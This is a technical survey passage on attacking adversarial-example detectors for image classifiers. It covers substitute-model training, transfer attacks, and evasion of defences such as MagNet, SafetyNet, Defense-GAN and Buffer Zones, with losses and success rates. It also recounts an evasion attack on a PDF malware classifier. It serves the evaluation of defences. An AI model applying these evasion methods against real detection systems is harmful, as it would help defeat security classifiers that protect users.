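To attack their detector, Yu and colleagues minimised $\lambda L_1+L_2+L_3+L_4$, where each term has its own purpose:

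- $L_1$ pulls the probabilities towards those of the original image with the true class and the target swapped, so that the wrong label is no more confident than the right one had been.
- $L_2$ is the average change in the probabilities when noise is added.
- $L_3$ is low if one gradient step towards a randomly chosen class nearly produces that label.
- $L_4$ is low if one gradient step away from the target class removes the target label.

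The last two stand in for the step count, and Yu and colleagues used BPDA for their gradients. They set $\lambda$ to 2 on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-10 to make sure the label changed.

The detector caught 49% of adversarial images from the best version of this attack on ImageNet at a 20% false positive rate, and 26.4% at 10%. The noise test caught more of the images when the search took small steps, and the test of steps towards a chosen class caught more when it took large ones. At a 20% false positive rate, for instance, going from small to large search steps cut the noise test's detection rate from 58.5% to 6.6% and raised the other test's from 20.5% to 72.4%. Yu and colleagues took this as a fundamental trade-off that any attacker would face.

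It could equally be a sign that one search was trying to meet too many goals at once, as Tramèr and colleagues suspected. They also found that, at a 10% false positive rate, 8.5% of attacks designed without knowledge of the detector got through when they used the ordinary training loss, compared with 32% when they used the Carlini-Wagner loss, although the two losses usually give similar results. The gap arose because the code's version of PGD followed the raw gradient instead of taking its sign, and the training loss's gradient can be 100,000 times smaller for an image the model classifies with high confidence than for one it classifies with low confidence.

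The detector used the same code to count steps. A confident image therefore needed many steps, even if the boundary was close, partly because each step was tiny. Yu and colleagues confirmed that they had left out the sign on purpose. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with the sign.

### Searching between two images

Tramèr and colleagues dropped the four-term loss and built the attack around a straight line. They ran 100 steps of PGD against the classifier alone to get a high-confidence adversarial image $x'$, then looked at the mixtures

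$$x_\alpha = \alpha\, x' + (1-\alpha)\, x .$$

At $\alpha=0$ the mixture is the natural image, and at $\alpha=1$ it is the adversarial one. The label changes at some $\alpha$ in between. Just past that point the image fails the noise test, and far past it the image fails the step test. The attack searches for a range of $\alpha$ between these where the image passes both. Every mixture changes each pixel by no more than $x'$ does, so the search cannot exceed the distortion limit.

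Trying 1,000 evenly spaced mixtures took several minutes per image, because each check runs the detector's own attack. It also missed some solutions, a few of which needed an $\alpha$ below 0.0001. Binary search can reach values that small in 14 halvings:

1. Test the mixture halfway between the current lower and upper limits for $\alpha$, which start at 0 and 1.
2. If it passes the noise test but fails the step test, it is too deep in the wrong class, so search the half nearer the natural image.
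3. If it fails the noise test but passes the step test, it is too close to the boundary, so search the half nearer $x'$.
4. If it passes both, stop. If it fails both, make a new $x'$ and start again.

Suppose $\alpha=0.5$ is too deep. The search moves to 0.25, finds that noise now changes the probabilities too much, and tries 0.375, which may pass both tests. (The paper prints the two updates the other way round. With its own definition of $x_\alpha$, a mixture that is already too deep would move deeper still.)

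This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with none of the attack images detected, under the distortion limits that Yu and colleagues had set. Changing an image to pass one test tends to make it fail the other, as the tests' designers argued, but some adversarial images pass both. The search found them using only the verdict of each test. The attacker still has to be able to run the two tests separately, since a single "rejected" would not show how to change the image.

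### When the natural logits are out of reach

Matching depends on being able to move the logits or features almost anywhere with a small change to the pixels. This is possible in ordinary networks, but much less so in adversarially trained ones, which are trained on PGD examples with their correct labels. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Engstrom and colleagues that it is hard to alter an image so that such a network represents it like an image of another class.

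Suppose a network assigns a cat image logits of 8 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", and assigns a natural dog image 2 and 8. Within the distortion limit, an attack on the cat image may match the dog image's logits exactly if the network is an ordinary one. If the network is adversarially trained, the attack might only reach 5 for "cat" and 5.5 for "dog". The label would still be wrong, but "dog" would lead by 0.5 instead of the natural image's 6, and a detector could look for that difference.

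Tramèr and colleagues expect that logit matching would probably fail if the test by Roth and colleagues guarded a network of this kind. They leave open how well the test would then work, and whether an attack whose loss included $s_2$ directly would do better. The defender would also lose accuracy on natural images. In Roth and colleagues' experiments, the adversarially trained version of their large CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of natural images correctly, compared with 96.2% for the ordinary version.

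## How does an attacker without the detector train a substitute for it?

Most of the attacks described so far use the detector's gradient or at least its decisions. A limited-knowledge attacker has neither, but can train a substitute, build adversarial examples against the substitute, and submit them to the real detector. Biggio and colleagues tried this in 2013 on software that flags malicious PDF files, a few years before detectors for image classifiers appeared.

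### A substitute trained on 100 files

They collected 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files and divided them at random into a training set and a test set of 500 each, five times. The classifiers they attacked represented each file as a list of about 100 keyword counts, which reflect the kinds of object in the file. Removing an object can corrupt a PDF file, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to 50.

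The limited-knowledge attacker knew which keywords the classifier counted and what type of classifier it was. To train a substitute, the attacker took 100 files from the test set, a fifth of the number the defender had trained on, and used the labels the real classifier gave them. The files' true labels worked about as well, because the real classifier labelled almost all of the files correctly.

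Biggio and colleagues trained five substitutes for each target, averaged the results, and set the false positive rate at 0.5%. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough for an attacker with perfect knowledge to get a malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a classifier that adds up weighted keyword counts and compares the total with a threshold. An attacker with a substitute succeeded only slightly less often.

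Neural networks were much harder to evade, even for an attacker with perfect knowledge. Their output hardly changed far from the decision boundary, so the search stopped after a few steps. This looks like the problem that later led Carlini and Wagner to use logits, since the attack worked on the network's output probability. Logits might not have solved it completely, because the network's hidden units can saturate too.

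Biggio and colleagues got round it by adding a term that pulls the search towards known harmless files. If $\hat g$ is the substitute's score, with high values meaning malicious, the attack minimises

$$\hat g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x,x_i)}{h}\right),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are harmless files and $d$ is the total difference in keyword counts. With their setting of $h=10$, a harmless file 10 keywords away contributes 0.37 to the sum, and one 50 keywords away contributes 0.007. This gave the search a direction to follow where the network's own output was flat, and it helped both kinds of attacker. Against linear classifiers it only slowed the attack down.

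The extra term also helps an attacker who uses a substitute. A model trained on 100 files has no data to constrain its scores in regions without files, so its scores there may be quite different from the real classifier's. The extra term keeps the search close to harmless files, where the two models are more likely to agree.

### Splitting the training data

Carlini and Wagner turned this into a standard test for detectors in their 2017 study:

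1. Split the training data in half.
2. Train the defender's model on one half and the attacker's model on the other, using the same method.
3. Attack the attacker's model with full knowledge of it.
4. Give the resulting images to the defender's model, and count how many get the target label without being rejected.

On MNIST, for example, each side trains on 30,000 images. Step 3 can use any of the perfect-knowledge attacks, because the attacker knows everything about their own copy. Unlike Biggio's attacker, this attacker never queries the defender's model for labels and gets only one try with each image.

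The procedure still assumes a well-informed attacker, who knows the detector's architecture and training method and has as much data as the defender, from the same source. If the detector is a separate model, the attacker also has the real classifier, so the only uncertainty is whether an adversarial example that evades the substitute will also evade the real detector. With the extra-class design of Grosse and colleagues, the real model must also give the example the wrong label that the substitute gave it.

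The attacker and defender don't need equal shares of the data. For kernel density estimation, Carlini and Wagner gave the defender 95% of the training images and the attacker the other 5%, which was enough.

If step 4 fails, the attacker may just have trained the wrong substitute. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), which compares 60 detectors of faked media, warns that a low success rate with one substitute can hide weaknesses that another would expose.

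### MagNet and its secret auto-encoders

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) proposed a defence that depends on keeping its parameters secret. It uses auto-encoders, networks trained to reproduce their input from a simpler hidden representation. MagNet trains them only on natural images, so they should reproduce natural images well and adversarial ones badly, and the defender doesn't need to guess which attack to train against.

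One kind of detector measures the reconstruction error $\|x-AE(x)\|$, where $AE(x)$ is the auto-encoder's version of the image, and rejects the image if the error is too large. This misses adversarial images that the auto-encoder reproduces fairly accurately. A second kind therefore compares the classifier's probabilities for the two versions. If these are $P$ and $Q$, and $M$ is their average, the score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

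$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{M_i},$$

which is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical.

Confident predictions would make this score useless, so MagNet first divides the logits by a number called the temperature. Suppose there are only two classes, and their logits differ by 20 for the original image and by 12 for the auto-encoder's version. The ordinary softmax gives the leading class a probability above 0.99999 both times. With a temperature of 10, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.77, which differ enough for the detector to use.

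If no detector rejects the image, MagNet passes it through an auto-encoder called the reformer and classifies the result. The reformer is meant to remove changes too small for the detectors to detect. It provides most of the defense at low $\kappa$, and the detectors provide most of it at high $\kappa$, because images that the classifier mislabels with more confidence have larger changes.

When attackers ignored MagNet, it rejected or correctly labelled more than 99% of the adversarial examples from nine of the ten attacks that Meng and Chen tried on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it did so for more than 75% of the examples from every attack. MagNet reduced accuracy on natural images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

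Meng and Chen conceded that MagNet could not stop an attacker who knew its parameters. They claimed that it could stop what they called a grey-box attacker, who knows the classifier completely and everything about MagNet except its parameters. This attacker has MagNet's training set, which the limited-knowledge attacker lacks.

They took their approach from cryptography, where a cipher can be public as long as the key is secret. The defender trains many auto-encoders and picks one at random for each session or even each image. To keep the auto-encoders from all behaving alike, the training loss rewards them for differing from their average output:

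$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{MSE}\big(x,AE_i(x)\big)-\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{MSE}\Big(AE_i(x),\tfrac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}AE_j(x)\Big).$$

Here MSE is the mean squared error, and $\alpha$ sets how much diversity counts relative to accurate reproduction.

To test this on CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen trained eight auto-encoders and ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on one at a time. The images almost always succeeded against the auto-encoder they were made to attack, but with any of the other seven, the classifier labelled over 90% of them correctly. When MagNet picked one of the eight at random, the classifier labelled about 81% correctly. This is consistent with an attacker who guesses the auto-encoder correctly one time in eight and otherwise fails about 92% of the time, so a larger collection would have raised the accuracy further.

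But the experiment tested a weak attacker. Meng and Chen removed the detectors, because the standard attack could not handle them, and used $\kappa=0$, which produces images that only just fool the network under attack. They also never tried to fool several auto-encoders with the same image, although their argument assumed that attackers could not feasibly fool them all.

### Attacking 32 auto-encoders at once

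Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, did just that. They trained 32 auto-encoders of their own, separate from the 16 that the defender would use, and looked for images that fooled all of their copies. With $R_j$ for the local reformers, $D_j$ for the local detectors' scores and $\tau_j$ for their thresholds, the attack solves

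$$\text{minimise}\quad \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell_c(x') + d\,\ell_d(x'),$$

$$\ell_c(x')=\sum_j \ell\big(R_j(x')\big),$$

$$\ell_d(x')=\sum_j\max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\;0\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual Carlini-Wagner loss. Its logits come from the real classifier, which the grey-box attacker has. The attack chooses both weights, $c$ and $d$, by binary search and runs 10,000 steps of gradient descent.

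The sums are meant to make the images transfer. An image that fools one auto-encoder may exploit a quirk of that auto-encoder's parameters. Such quirks are less useful for fooling 32 auto-encoders, so the search has to find changes that work on most auto-encoders trained this way. Carlini and Wagner had used the same idea against dropout, summing the loss over several frozen networks.

The cut-offs in both losses also limit unnecessary perturbation. A local detector that accepts the image adds nothing to $\ell_d$, so the search can focus on the detectors that still reject it.

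They set $\kappa$ to 1, so the loss can keep falling until the target class leads by 1 logit after every local reformer. If the defender's reformer then reduces that lead by 0.6, the target class still leads by 0.4, whereas a local lead of 0.1 would have become a deficit of 0.5.

The detector thresholds provide a similar margin. Carlini and Wagner set theirs to reject 1% of natural images, while the defender's rejected 0.1%. MagNet's validation set for MNIST has 5,000 images, so their threshold would reject 50 of them and the defender's would reject 5. If those thresholds were reconstruction errors of 0.04 and 0.05, an image that barely passed theirs could have an error up to 25% larger with the defender's auto-encoder and still pass.

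The 0.1% limit comes from MagNet's MNIST version. On CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen allowed 0.5% for the detector based on reconstruction error and 1% for those based on divergence. If Carlini and Wagner reproduced those settings, the margin on CIFAR-10 was smaller for the reconstruction-error detector and zero for the divergence detectors.

They attacked the first 1,000 test images of each data set, with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target.

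| Data set | Success against MagNet | Mean $L_2$ distortion, undefended | Mean $L_2$ distortion, MagNet | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 | 37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 50% |

The MNIST distortion is well below about 3.8, the level at which people start to notice something odd. Carlini and Wagner did not tune their settings and expected tuning to reduce the distortion. They did not test the choices separately, so it is unclear how much the 32 auto-encoders, the margin and the stricter thresholds each contributed.

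The result contradicts MagNet's central claim, because the attacker never had the defender's auto-encoders. Carlini and Wagner advise anyone whose defence relies on secret parameters to test it against examples built on a copy of the defence. Testing against examples built on the undefended classifier makes such a defence look stronger than it is.

Attackers may not even need the copy. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked only the bare classifier, as if they had never heard of MagNet. They added the $L_1$ distance, which is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, to the Carlini-Wagner loss:

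$$\text{minimise}\quad c\,\ell(x')+\|x'-x\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x'-x\|_1 .$$

After each step, the attack removes any pixel change smaller than $\beta$ and shrinks the remaining changes by $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, a change of 0.05 disappears and a change of 0.3 becomes 0.2. This leaves a sharper pattern on fewer pixels. About 90% of these images got past MagNet on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack.

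Lu and colleagues could not reproduce MagNet's published performance, so their copy was probably weaker than the original. The 52% for the ordinary attack on CIFAR-10 also suggests this, because Meng and Chen reported that MagNet stopped over 80% of such images at every $\kappa$ they tried. The MNIST result is more convincing because the copy stopped 90% of the ordinary attacks there.

A substitute still seems to have advantages. The most successful $L_1$ attacks accepted any wrong label, yet their average $L_2$ distortions, 2.80 on MNIST and 0.81 on CIFAR-10, were both higher than in the attack on 32 auto-encoders.

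### Substitutes trained on the target's answers

An attacker who lacks the training data may still be able to send inputs to the target and see its outputs. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) assumed that the attacker sees only the label the target assigns to each input. Their attacker starts with a small set of images, asks the target to label them, and trains a substitute on the labeled images.

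A hundred images are too few to copy a classifier well, and labelling random noise did not help. Papernot and colleagues therefore used the substitute to choose the next queries. For an image $x$ that the target labels $y$, they computed how each pixel affects the substitute's output $F(x)_y$ and made a new image

$$x_{\text{new}} = x+\lambda\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F(x)_y\big),\qquad \lambda=0.1 .$$

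The target labels the new images, and the attacker retrains the substitute on the enlarged set. The set doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The attacker tries to find inputs along directions in which the output changes quickly, because labels there reveal the most about the target's boundaries.

Papernot and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier that the online service MetaMind had trained for them on MNIST. They trained one substitute starting from 150 MNIST test images, and MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the examples they built with it. They trained another starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. That substitute labelled only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, but MetaMind's classifier still mislabelled 78.72% of the examples built with it. A substitute can therefore be useful even if it is inaccurate, and the attacker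 does not need data from the defender's source. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google mislabelled 96.19% and 88.94% of the examples after 800 queries.

These attacks changed each pixel by up to 0.3, which can add up to an $L_2$ distance of 8.4 on MNIST. That is more than twice the distance at which people start to notice something odd. The digits stayed readable, but the rates aren't comparable with those of the Carlini-Wagner attacks.

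The experiments also suggest that knowing the target's architecture helps the attacker. Against a local MNIST classifier, with changes of up to 0.4, examples from a substitute with the same architecture fooled the classifier 76% of the time. Examples from substitutes with eight other architectures fooled it between 43% and 66% of the time. Papernot and colleagues call the effect limited, and the choice of architecture mattered less when they allowed larger changes.

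Later work tries to train substitutes without real images. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) trains them on pictures from an image generator, using only labels and a limited number of queries. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports an attack on artificial data that needs 45,000 queries. Two earlier attacks did 6% to 9.5% better but used 8 million queries.

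### Using logits and detector scores

Papernot's targets had no detectors. In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) attacked two systems that did, and gave the attacker more information. Their attacker can send any image to the system and see the classifier's logits and the detector's output, but does not have the training data or either model's parameters.

They make many copies of the images they want to alter, add different amounts of random noise $r_i$, and record the target's logits for all of them. They then train the substitute to reproduce those logits, by minimising

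$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big(Z^{\text{target}}_j(x_i+r_i)-Z^{\text{sub}}_j(x_i+r_i)\Big)^2$$

over $N$ noisy images and $K$ classes. Noise rarely changes a label, but it does change the logits slightly, and these changes show the substitute how the target behaves around each image. In a test on an undefended MNIST network, the attack needed a mean $L_2$ distortion of 1.57 with noisy copies and 3.10 without them. A direct attack on the network needed 1.25.

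The attacker also keeps querying the real system during the search to check whether the current image fools it. If the search fails, the attacker starts again with a larger $\kappa$. The split-data attacker gets no such feedback.

| Method | What the attacker gets from the target | Data for the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | labels for 100 files | 100 files from the same source |
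| Split data (Carlini and Wagner) | the classifier itself, if separate; nothing from the detector | up to half of the training set |
| Papernot and colleagues | labels only | 100 to 150 starting images for MNIST, then synthetic ones |
| Hashemi and colleagues | logits and detector output, also during the search | noisy copies of the images to be altered |

The first of the two systems was SafetyNet, which Jiajun Lu, Theerasit Issaranon and David Forsyth proposed in 2017. It rounds the activations of a late layer to a few fixed levels and passes them to a support vector machine, so the attacker gets no useful gradient. It also rejects an image if the second most likely class has more than a quarter of the top class's probability. Hashemi and colleagues had to rebuild SafetyNet because its designers had not published their code. They then trained two substitutes on the classifier's logits and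 another on the detector's probabilities. The substitute detector took in raw pixels because the attacker was assumed not to know which layer the real detector used. The attack succeeded on 98% of 100 MNIST images, with a mean distortion of 3.37.

The second system, Defense-GAN, comes from a 2018 paper by Samangouei and colleagues. It uses a network that generates realistic digits to find the one closest to the input, then classifies that digit instead. If even the closest digit differs too much from the input, it rejects the image. This search makes each query slow, so Hashemi and colleagues attacked only 15 images, succeeding on 80% of them with a mean distortion of 4.00. They suspect that Defense-GAN removed much of the noise they had added, so the logits varied too little for the substitute to learn from.

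Hashemi and colleagues got better results with a simpler substitute, which they trained on noisy MNIST test images with ordinary labels, without querying Defense-GAN. The attack succeeded on all 100 images at a mean distortion of 3.23. They describe this attacker as knowing nothing about the defence, but the search still checked its images against Defense-GAN. To save time, it first tried a faster version of Defense-GAN, which an attacker could run only by knowing what the defence was.

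The detector's threshold in this test was also very lenient. Hashemi and colleagues set it at the largest error for any natural image that the system labelled correctly, so the detector rejected none of those 9,713 images. A threshold with a 1% false positive rate would have been stricter and might have caught some of the attacks.

Hashemi and colleagues also ran Papernot's label-only attack on both systems. It never succeeded against SafetyNet and succeeded at most 7% of the time against Defense-GAN. At the largest change they tried against Defense-GAN, 92 of 100 images fooled the classifier, but the detector rejected them all. They conclude that label-only attacks give defenders a false sense of security. However, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from seeing logits, because the label-only attack took one large step and had no substitute for the detector to guide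 images towards being accepted.

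## How often do examples built on a substitute pass the real detector?

Carlini and Wagner reported limited-knowledge results for four of the ten detectors in their 2017 study. For three, they give success rates, which reached 98% when the attacker allowed enough distortion. For kernel density estimation, they say only that the attack still succeeded.

| Target | Data set | What the attacker held | Success | Mean $L_2$ distortion |
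|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended classifier | MNIST | own classifier, trained on the other half of the data | 98% | 5.1 |
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | own copy of the retrained network, from the other half | 98% | 5.3 |
| Network on inner layers (Metzen and colleagues) | MNIST | the real classifier; own detector, from the other half | 84%, or 98% with more distortion | not stated; 28% higher for the 98% |
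| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | the real classifier; 5% of the training images | no rate given | 3.81, as with perfect knowledge |
| Dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | own copy of the network, trained on different images | 90%, or 98% with more distortion | 3.68, or 4.23 for the 98% |

The extra-class design was compared with an undefended classifier, and the attacker had no access to the real model in either test. Adding the detector raised the distortion by 4% and did not change the success rate.

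It is unclear which dataset the result for Metzen's detector comes from. The study gives the transfer rates as MNIST results but doesn't describe an MNIST version of the detector. It describes the detector as one for CIFAR-10 only, because it reads the inner layers of a type of network that people seldom use on MNIST, and all its other figures for this detector come from CIFAR-10, so the MNIST label may be a mistake. If the test used CIFAR-10, a 28% increase on the perfect-knowledge distortion of 0.227 would give about 0.29, which fits the remark that the images still looked unaltered.

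An attacker who has the classifier can closely approximate the kernel density estimation detector's score. The score is an average over training images, and another sample of images from the same source gives nearly the same average. Five per cent of the MNIST training set is 3,000 images, or about 300 per digit, whereas the perfect-knowledge attack had used only 100.

### What it costs not to have the model

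With perfect knowledge of the extra-class network, the attack needed a mean distortion of 2.26. With a substitute, it needed 5.3, about 2.3 times as much. Spread evenly over an MNIST image, a distortion of 5.3 changes each pixel by about 48 steps out of 255, compared with about 21 for a distortion of 2.26. Changes become noticeable at a distortion of about 3.8, well below the 5.3 needed with a substitute.

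Very little of that cost comes from the detector. On the undefended network, the distortion rose from 2.05 to 5.1, a factor of 2.5. The detector added about 0.2 whether or not the attacker had the model. Someone who kept an ordinary classifier secret and ran no detector would therefore have had nearly the same protection. (The factors are approximate, because the models in the substitute test had only half the training data.)

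Not knowing the detector was much less of a handicap for attackers who had the real classifier. They needed 28% more distortion to evade Metzen's detector than attackers who knew it, and no extra distortion to evade kernel density estimation.

The dropout test runs the classifier many times instead of using a separate detector, so an attacker without access to the detector had no access to the classifier either. The attack still reached a 98% success rate with only 15% more distortion than the perfect-knowledge attack. The perfect-knowledge attack already had to fool random versions of the network that it had never seen, so fooling a separately trained network was just a little harder.

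The dropout figures also suggest that 5.1 and 5.3 are higher than they need to be. The attack on dropout reached the same 98% at 4.23, less than the baseline attack needed against a network with no detector, probably because it summed its loss over many frozen networks while the baseline attacked a single one. An attacker facing the extra-class network could train several substitutes and sum the loss over them, though the study did not try this.

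For CIFAR-10, the study reports only that transferable examples need about four times the distortion of ordinary ones. Four times 0.169 is about 0.7, and Carlini and Wagner could not see distortion of 1.1 on that data set. Attacking without access to the model therefore makes the changes visible on MNIST, but probably not on CIFAR-10.

### Did the study break all ten without the detector?

In their list of contributions, Carlini and Wagner say they "break all existing detection methods in the white-box (and black-box) setting". In their conclusion, they mention only white-box attacks. Their experiments support the broader claim much better for some detectors than for others.

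For the separate detection network by Gong and colleagues, they report that the results were identical to those for the extra class, without giving figures. They report no limited-knowledge test for the other five:

- **The batch test by Grosse and colleagues, and Li and Li's PCA on the inner layers.** Ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples already got past both.
- **Li and Li's blur.** It has no trained parameters, so an attacker who knows the type of defence and holds the classifier has perfect knowledge of it.
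- **The PCA test by Hendrycks and Gimpel.** Its parameters are the principal components and the usual spread along each, which an attacker could estimate from other images. On MNIST, leaving the blank border alone might be enough, and on CIFAR-10 the test had already failed.
- **The reduced-input classifier by Bhagoji and colleagues.** Here the attacker lacks the classifier itself, and the wrong label has to carry over from one separately trained network to another. Nothing in the study measures how often that happens for this design.

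Only the last of these is a real gap, and it is small because the design never rejects an image and gave less protection than an ordinary convolutional network.

A more serious weakness is that all of these transfer rates are for MNIST. There was little point in testing transfer on CIFAR-10 for several detectors, because they already worked poorly there. The extra-class and separate-network detectors had to reject 40% of natural CIFAR-10 images to catch 70% of adversarial ones, and kernel density estimation failed outright. But the dropout test worked better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and the study includes no CIFAR-10 transfer rate for it. The best evidence from CIFAR-10 is Carlini and Wagner's later attack on MagNet, which succeeded on every image.

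The attackers were also unusually well informed. None of the figures measures how often examples pass the detector when the attacker guesses the architecture wrongly or has to collect images elsewhere.

### A warning about transfer

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that transfer attacks need a highly similar source model, and that even the best "typically succeed less than half of the time".

Examples built on a substitute can miss weaknesses that a direct attack finds, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with k-Winners-Take-All, a classifier without a detector. Each of its layers keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so the gradient changes abruptly as the image changes, and PGD fails to find a useful direction. Its designers had also tried examples built on an independently trained copy, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues instead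 attacked the real model, averaging its gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step. This reduced accuracy under attack from the designers' claimed 13.1% to 0% for the ordinary version, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one.

A low transfer rate is weak evidence that a detector is secure. Suppose a paper claims that its defence keeps 50% accuracy under attack, and a transfer attack fools the defence on 40% of images. The defence then keeps 60% accuracy, which looks better than claimed, even if a direct attack would have reduced its accuracy to zero. A high transfer rate, like those of 2017, is still good evidence that a detector is insecure.

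Distortion partly explains the remaining gap between "less than half" and 98%. The 2017 attack had no fixed limit on distortion, and the attacker could keep raising the confidence margin until the images transferred. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) trained a substitute on the outputs of an undefended CIFAR-10 network and attacked the substitute in several ways. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which keeps distortion minimal, fooled the real network on 1.4% of images. A momentum attack, which resembles PGD but carries over part of its direction from step to step, fooled it on 74%.

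However, a distortion limit is not always tight. The common limit of 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10 allows an $L_2$ distance of up to 1.7, more than double the roughly 0.7 that seems necessary for transfer there. So the limit alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

Success also depends on whether the attack has to transfer to the classifier as well as the detector. Suppose the real classifier mislabels half of the images built on substitutes, and the real detector passes 84% of them. If the two outcomes are independent, 42% of the images achieve both. An attacker who has the real classifier can ensure the wrong label, and so succeeds 84% of the time. The attacker had the classifier in the tests of Metzen's detector and kernel density estimation, while Tramèr and colleagues were writing about attackers who lack it.

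Success also depends on the model under attack. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested transfer attacks on ImageNet classifiers without detectors. One of the strongest attacks succeeded 87.39% of the time against an ordinary classifier and 2.17% against an adversarially trained one. "Less than half" is therefore not a ceiling for ordinary networks, which include the classifiers behind the 2017 detectors. Success also depends on whether the attacker copies the defence, as Carlini and Wagner's attackers always did with the detector they faced. In *RobustBlack*, using adversarially trained substitutes raised success rates by an average of 6.49 percentage points, much less than the gap between the two classifiers.

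### Two detectors that answer queries

Few later studies test substitutes against detectors, and most of them leave out the copy of the detector. In the largest, Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences, two of which can reject an image. One is the noise test by Roth and colleagues. The other, Buffer Zones, passes the image through several classifiers, each of which first applies its own secret transformation, and rejects the image unless they all agree on the label.

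The weaker of the two attackers tested trains an ordinary classifier on the defender's training images with their original labels and knows nothing about the defence. The stronger one also sends those images to the defended system and trains on the labels it returns, adding new images by Papernot's method. Both use a small convolutional network as the substitute. An attack succeeds only if the system mislabels the image and does not reject it.

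The table shows success rates for the momentum attack when any wrong label counts as a success, calculated from the accuracies that Mahmood and colleagues report.

| Target | CIFAR-10, original labels | CIFAR-10, target's labels | Fashion-MNIST, original labels | Fashion-MNIST, target's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 61.6% | 74.1% | 64.9% | 88.9% |
| Noise test | 38.3% | 42.2% | 63.4% | 86.5% |
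| Buffer Zones, 2 classifiers | 30.1% | 24.8% | 20.2% | 26.9% |
| Buffer Zones, 8 classifiers | 10.8% | 7.4% | 9.7% | 8.0% |

(Fashion-MNIST has the format of MNIST, with pictures of clothing instead of digits.)

On CIFAR-10, the noise test reduced the stronger attacker's success from 74.1% to 42.2%, but it also lowered accuracy on natural images by 21 percentage points. Roth and colleagues had reported a false positive rate of 0.2% on their own CIFAR-10 network, so Mahmood and colleagues must have run a far stricter version. At a usable threshold, more attacks would have succeeded. On Fashion-MNIST, the test lowered accuracy by 18 points and stopped almost no attacks.

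Buffer Zones did much better, though it also reduced accuracy on natural images. With eight classifiers, accuracy fell by 17 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on Fashion-MNIST. Mahmood and van Dijk had helped design this defence. In *BUZz* (2019), they and their co-authors had already reported that the best attack they knew of succeeded only 7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Fashion-MNIST.

Neither attacker in the table tried to evade a detector. The stronger one discarded every image that the system rejected, so its substitute was never trained to predict rejections. Mahmood and colleagues did this to keep the attack simple, and they leave open whether training on the rejected images would help. They suggest that rejecting images weakens the attacker by leaving less training data for the substitute. The Buffer Zones results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this, since the attack was slightly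 less successful when it queried the system than when it used the original labels.

An attacker who knew the design could train several classifiers, using transformations the attacker makes up, and look for an image that fools them all, as Carlini and Wagner did against MagNet. Until someone tries this, the 7.4% figure applies only to an attacker who ignores the detector.

Mahmood and colleagues do not consider the 2017 study's black-box attack adaptive, because the attacker had no access to the defender's training data. That is fair, but the 2017 attacker had a copy of the detector, which the attacker in Mahmood and colleagues' study did not. An attacker with the training data, the system's answers and a copy of the detector would be stronger than either.

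In their tests, limiting the stronger attacker to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set (500 images) cut its success rate from 74.1% to 20.7% on the undefended network and from 42.2% to 10.3% on the noise test.

### Later attackers who copied the detector

In *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020) gave the attacker a substitute detector, and the attack mostly failed. The attacker may change only one small rectangle, up to 6.25% of the image, though the changes inside it can be large. The detector subtracts a smoothed version of the image from the original and passes the difference to a small neural network. It also rejects images whose top two logits are too close together.

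The attacker knew the CIFAR-10 classifier and the detector's training data, and could see the detector's verdicts while training the substitute. All the resulting images fooled the classifier, but only 15.22% also got past the real detector. This result is the clearest published counterexample to the 2017 pattern.

The detector's secrecy seems to explain only part of why attacks built on a substitute succeeded just 15.22% of the time. With full knowledge of the detector and a randomly placed patch, the same researchers succeeded 22.82% of the time when they also kept the distortion small, and 32.05% when they didn't. Using a substitute therefore reduced the success rate by roughly a third to a half. When the researchers counted an attack on an image as successful if any of 40 patch positions worked, the full-knowledge rates rose to 72.65% and 87.8%. An attacker with a substitute could also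 try many positions, so 15.22% may understate the risk to any one image.

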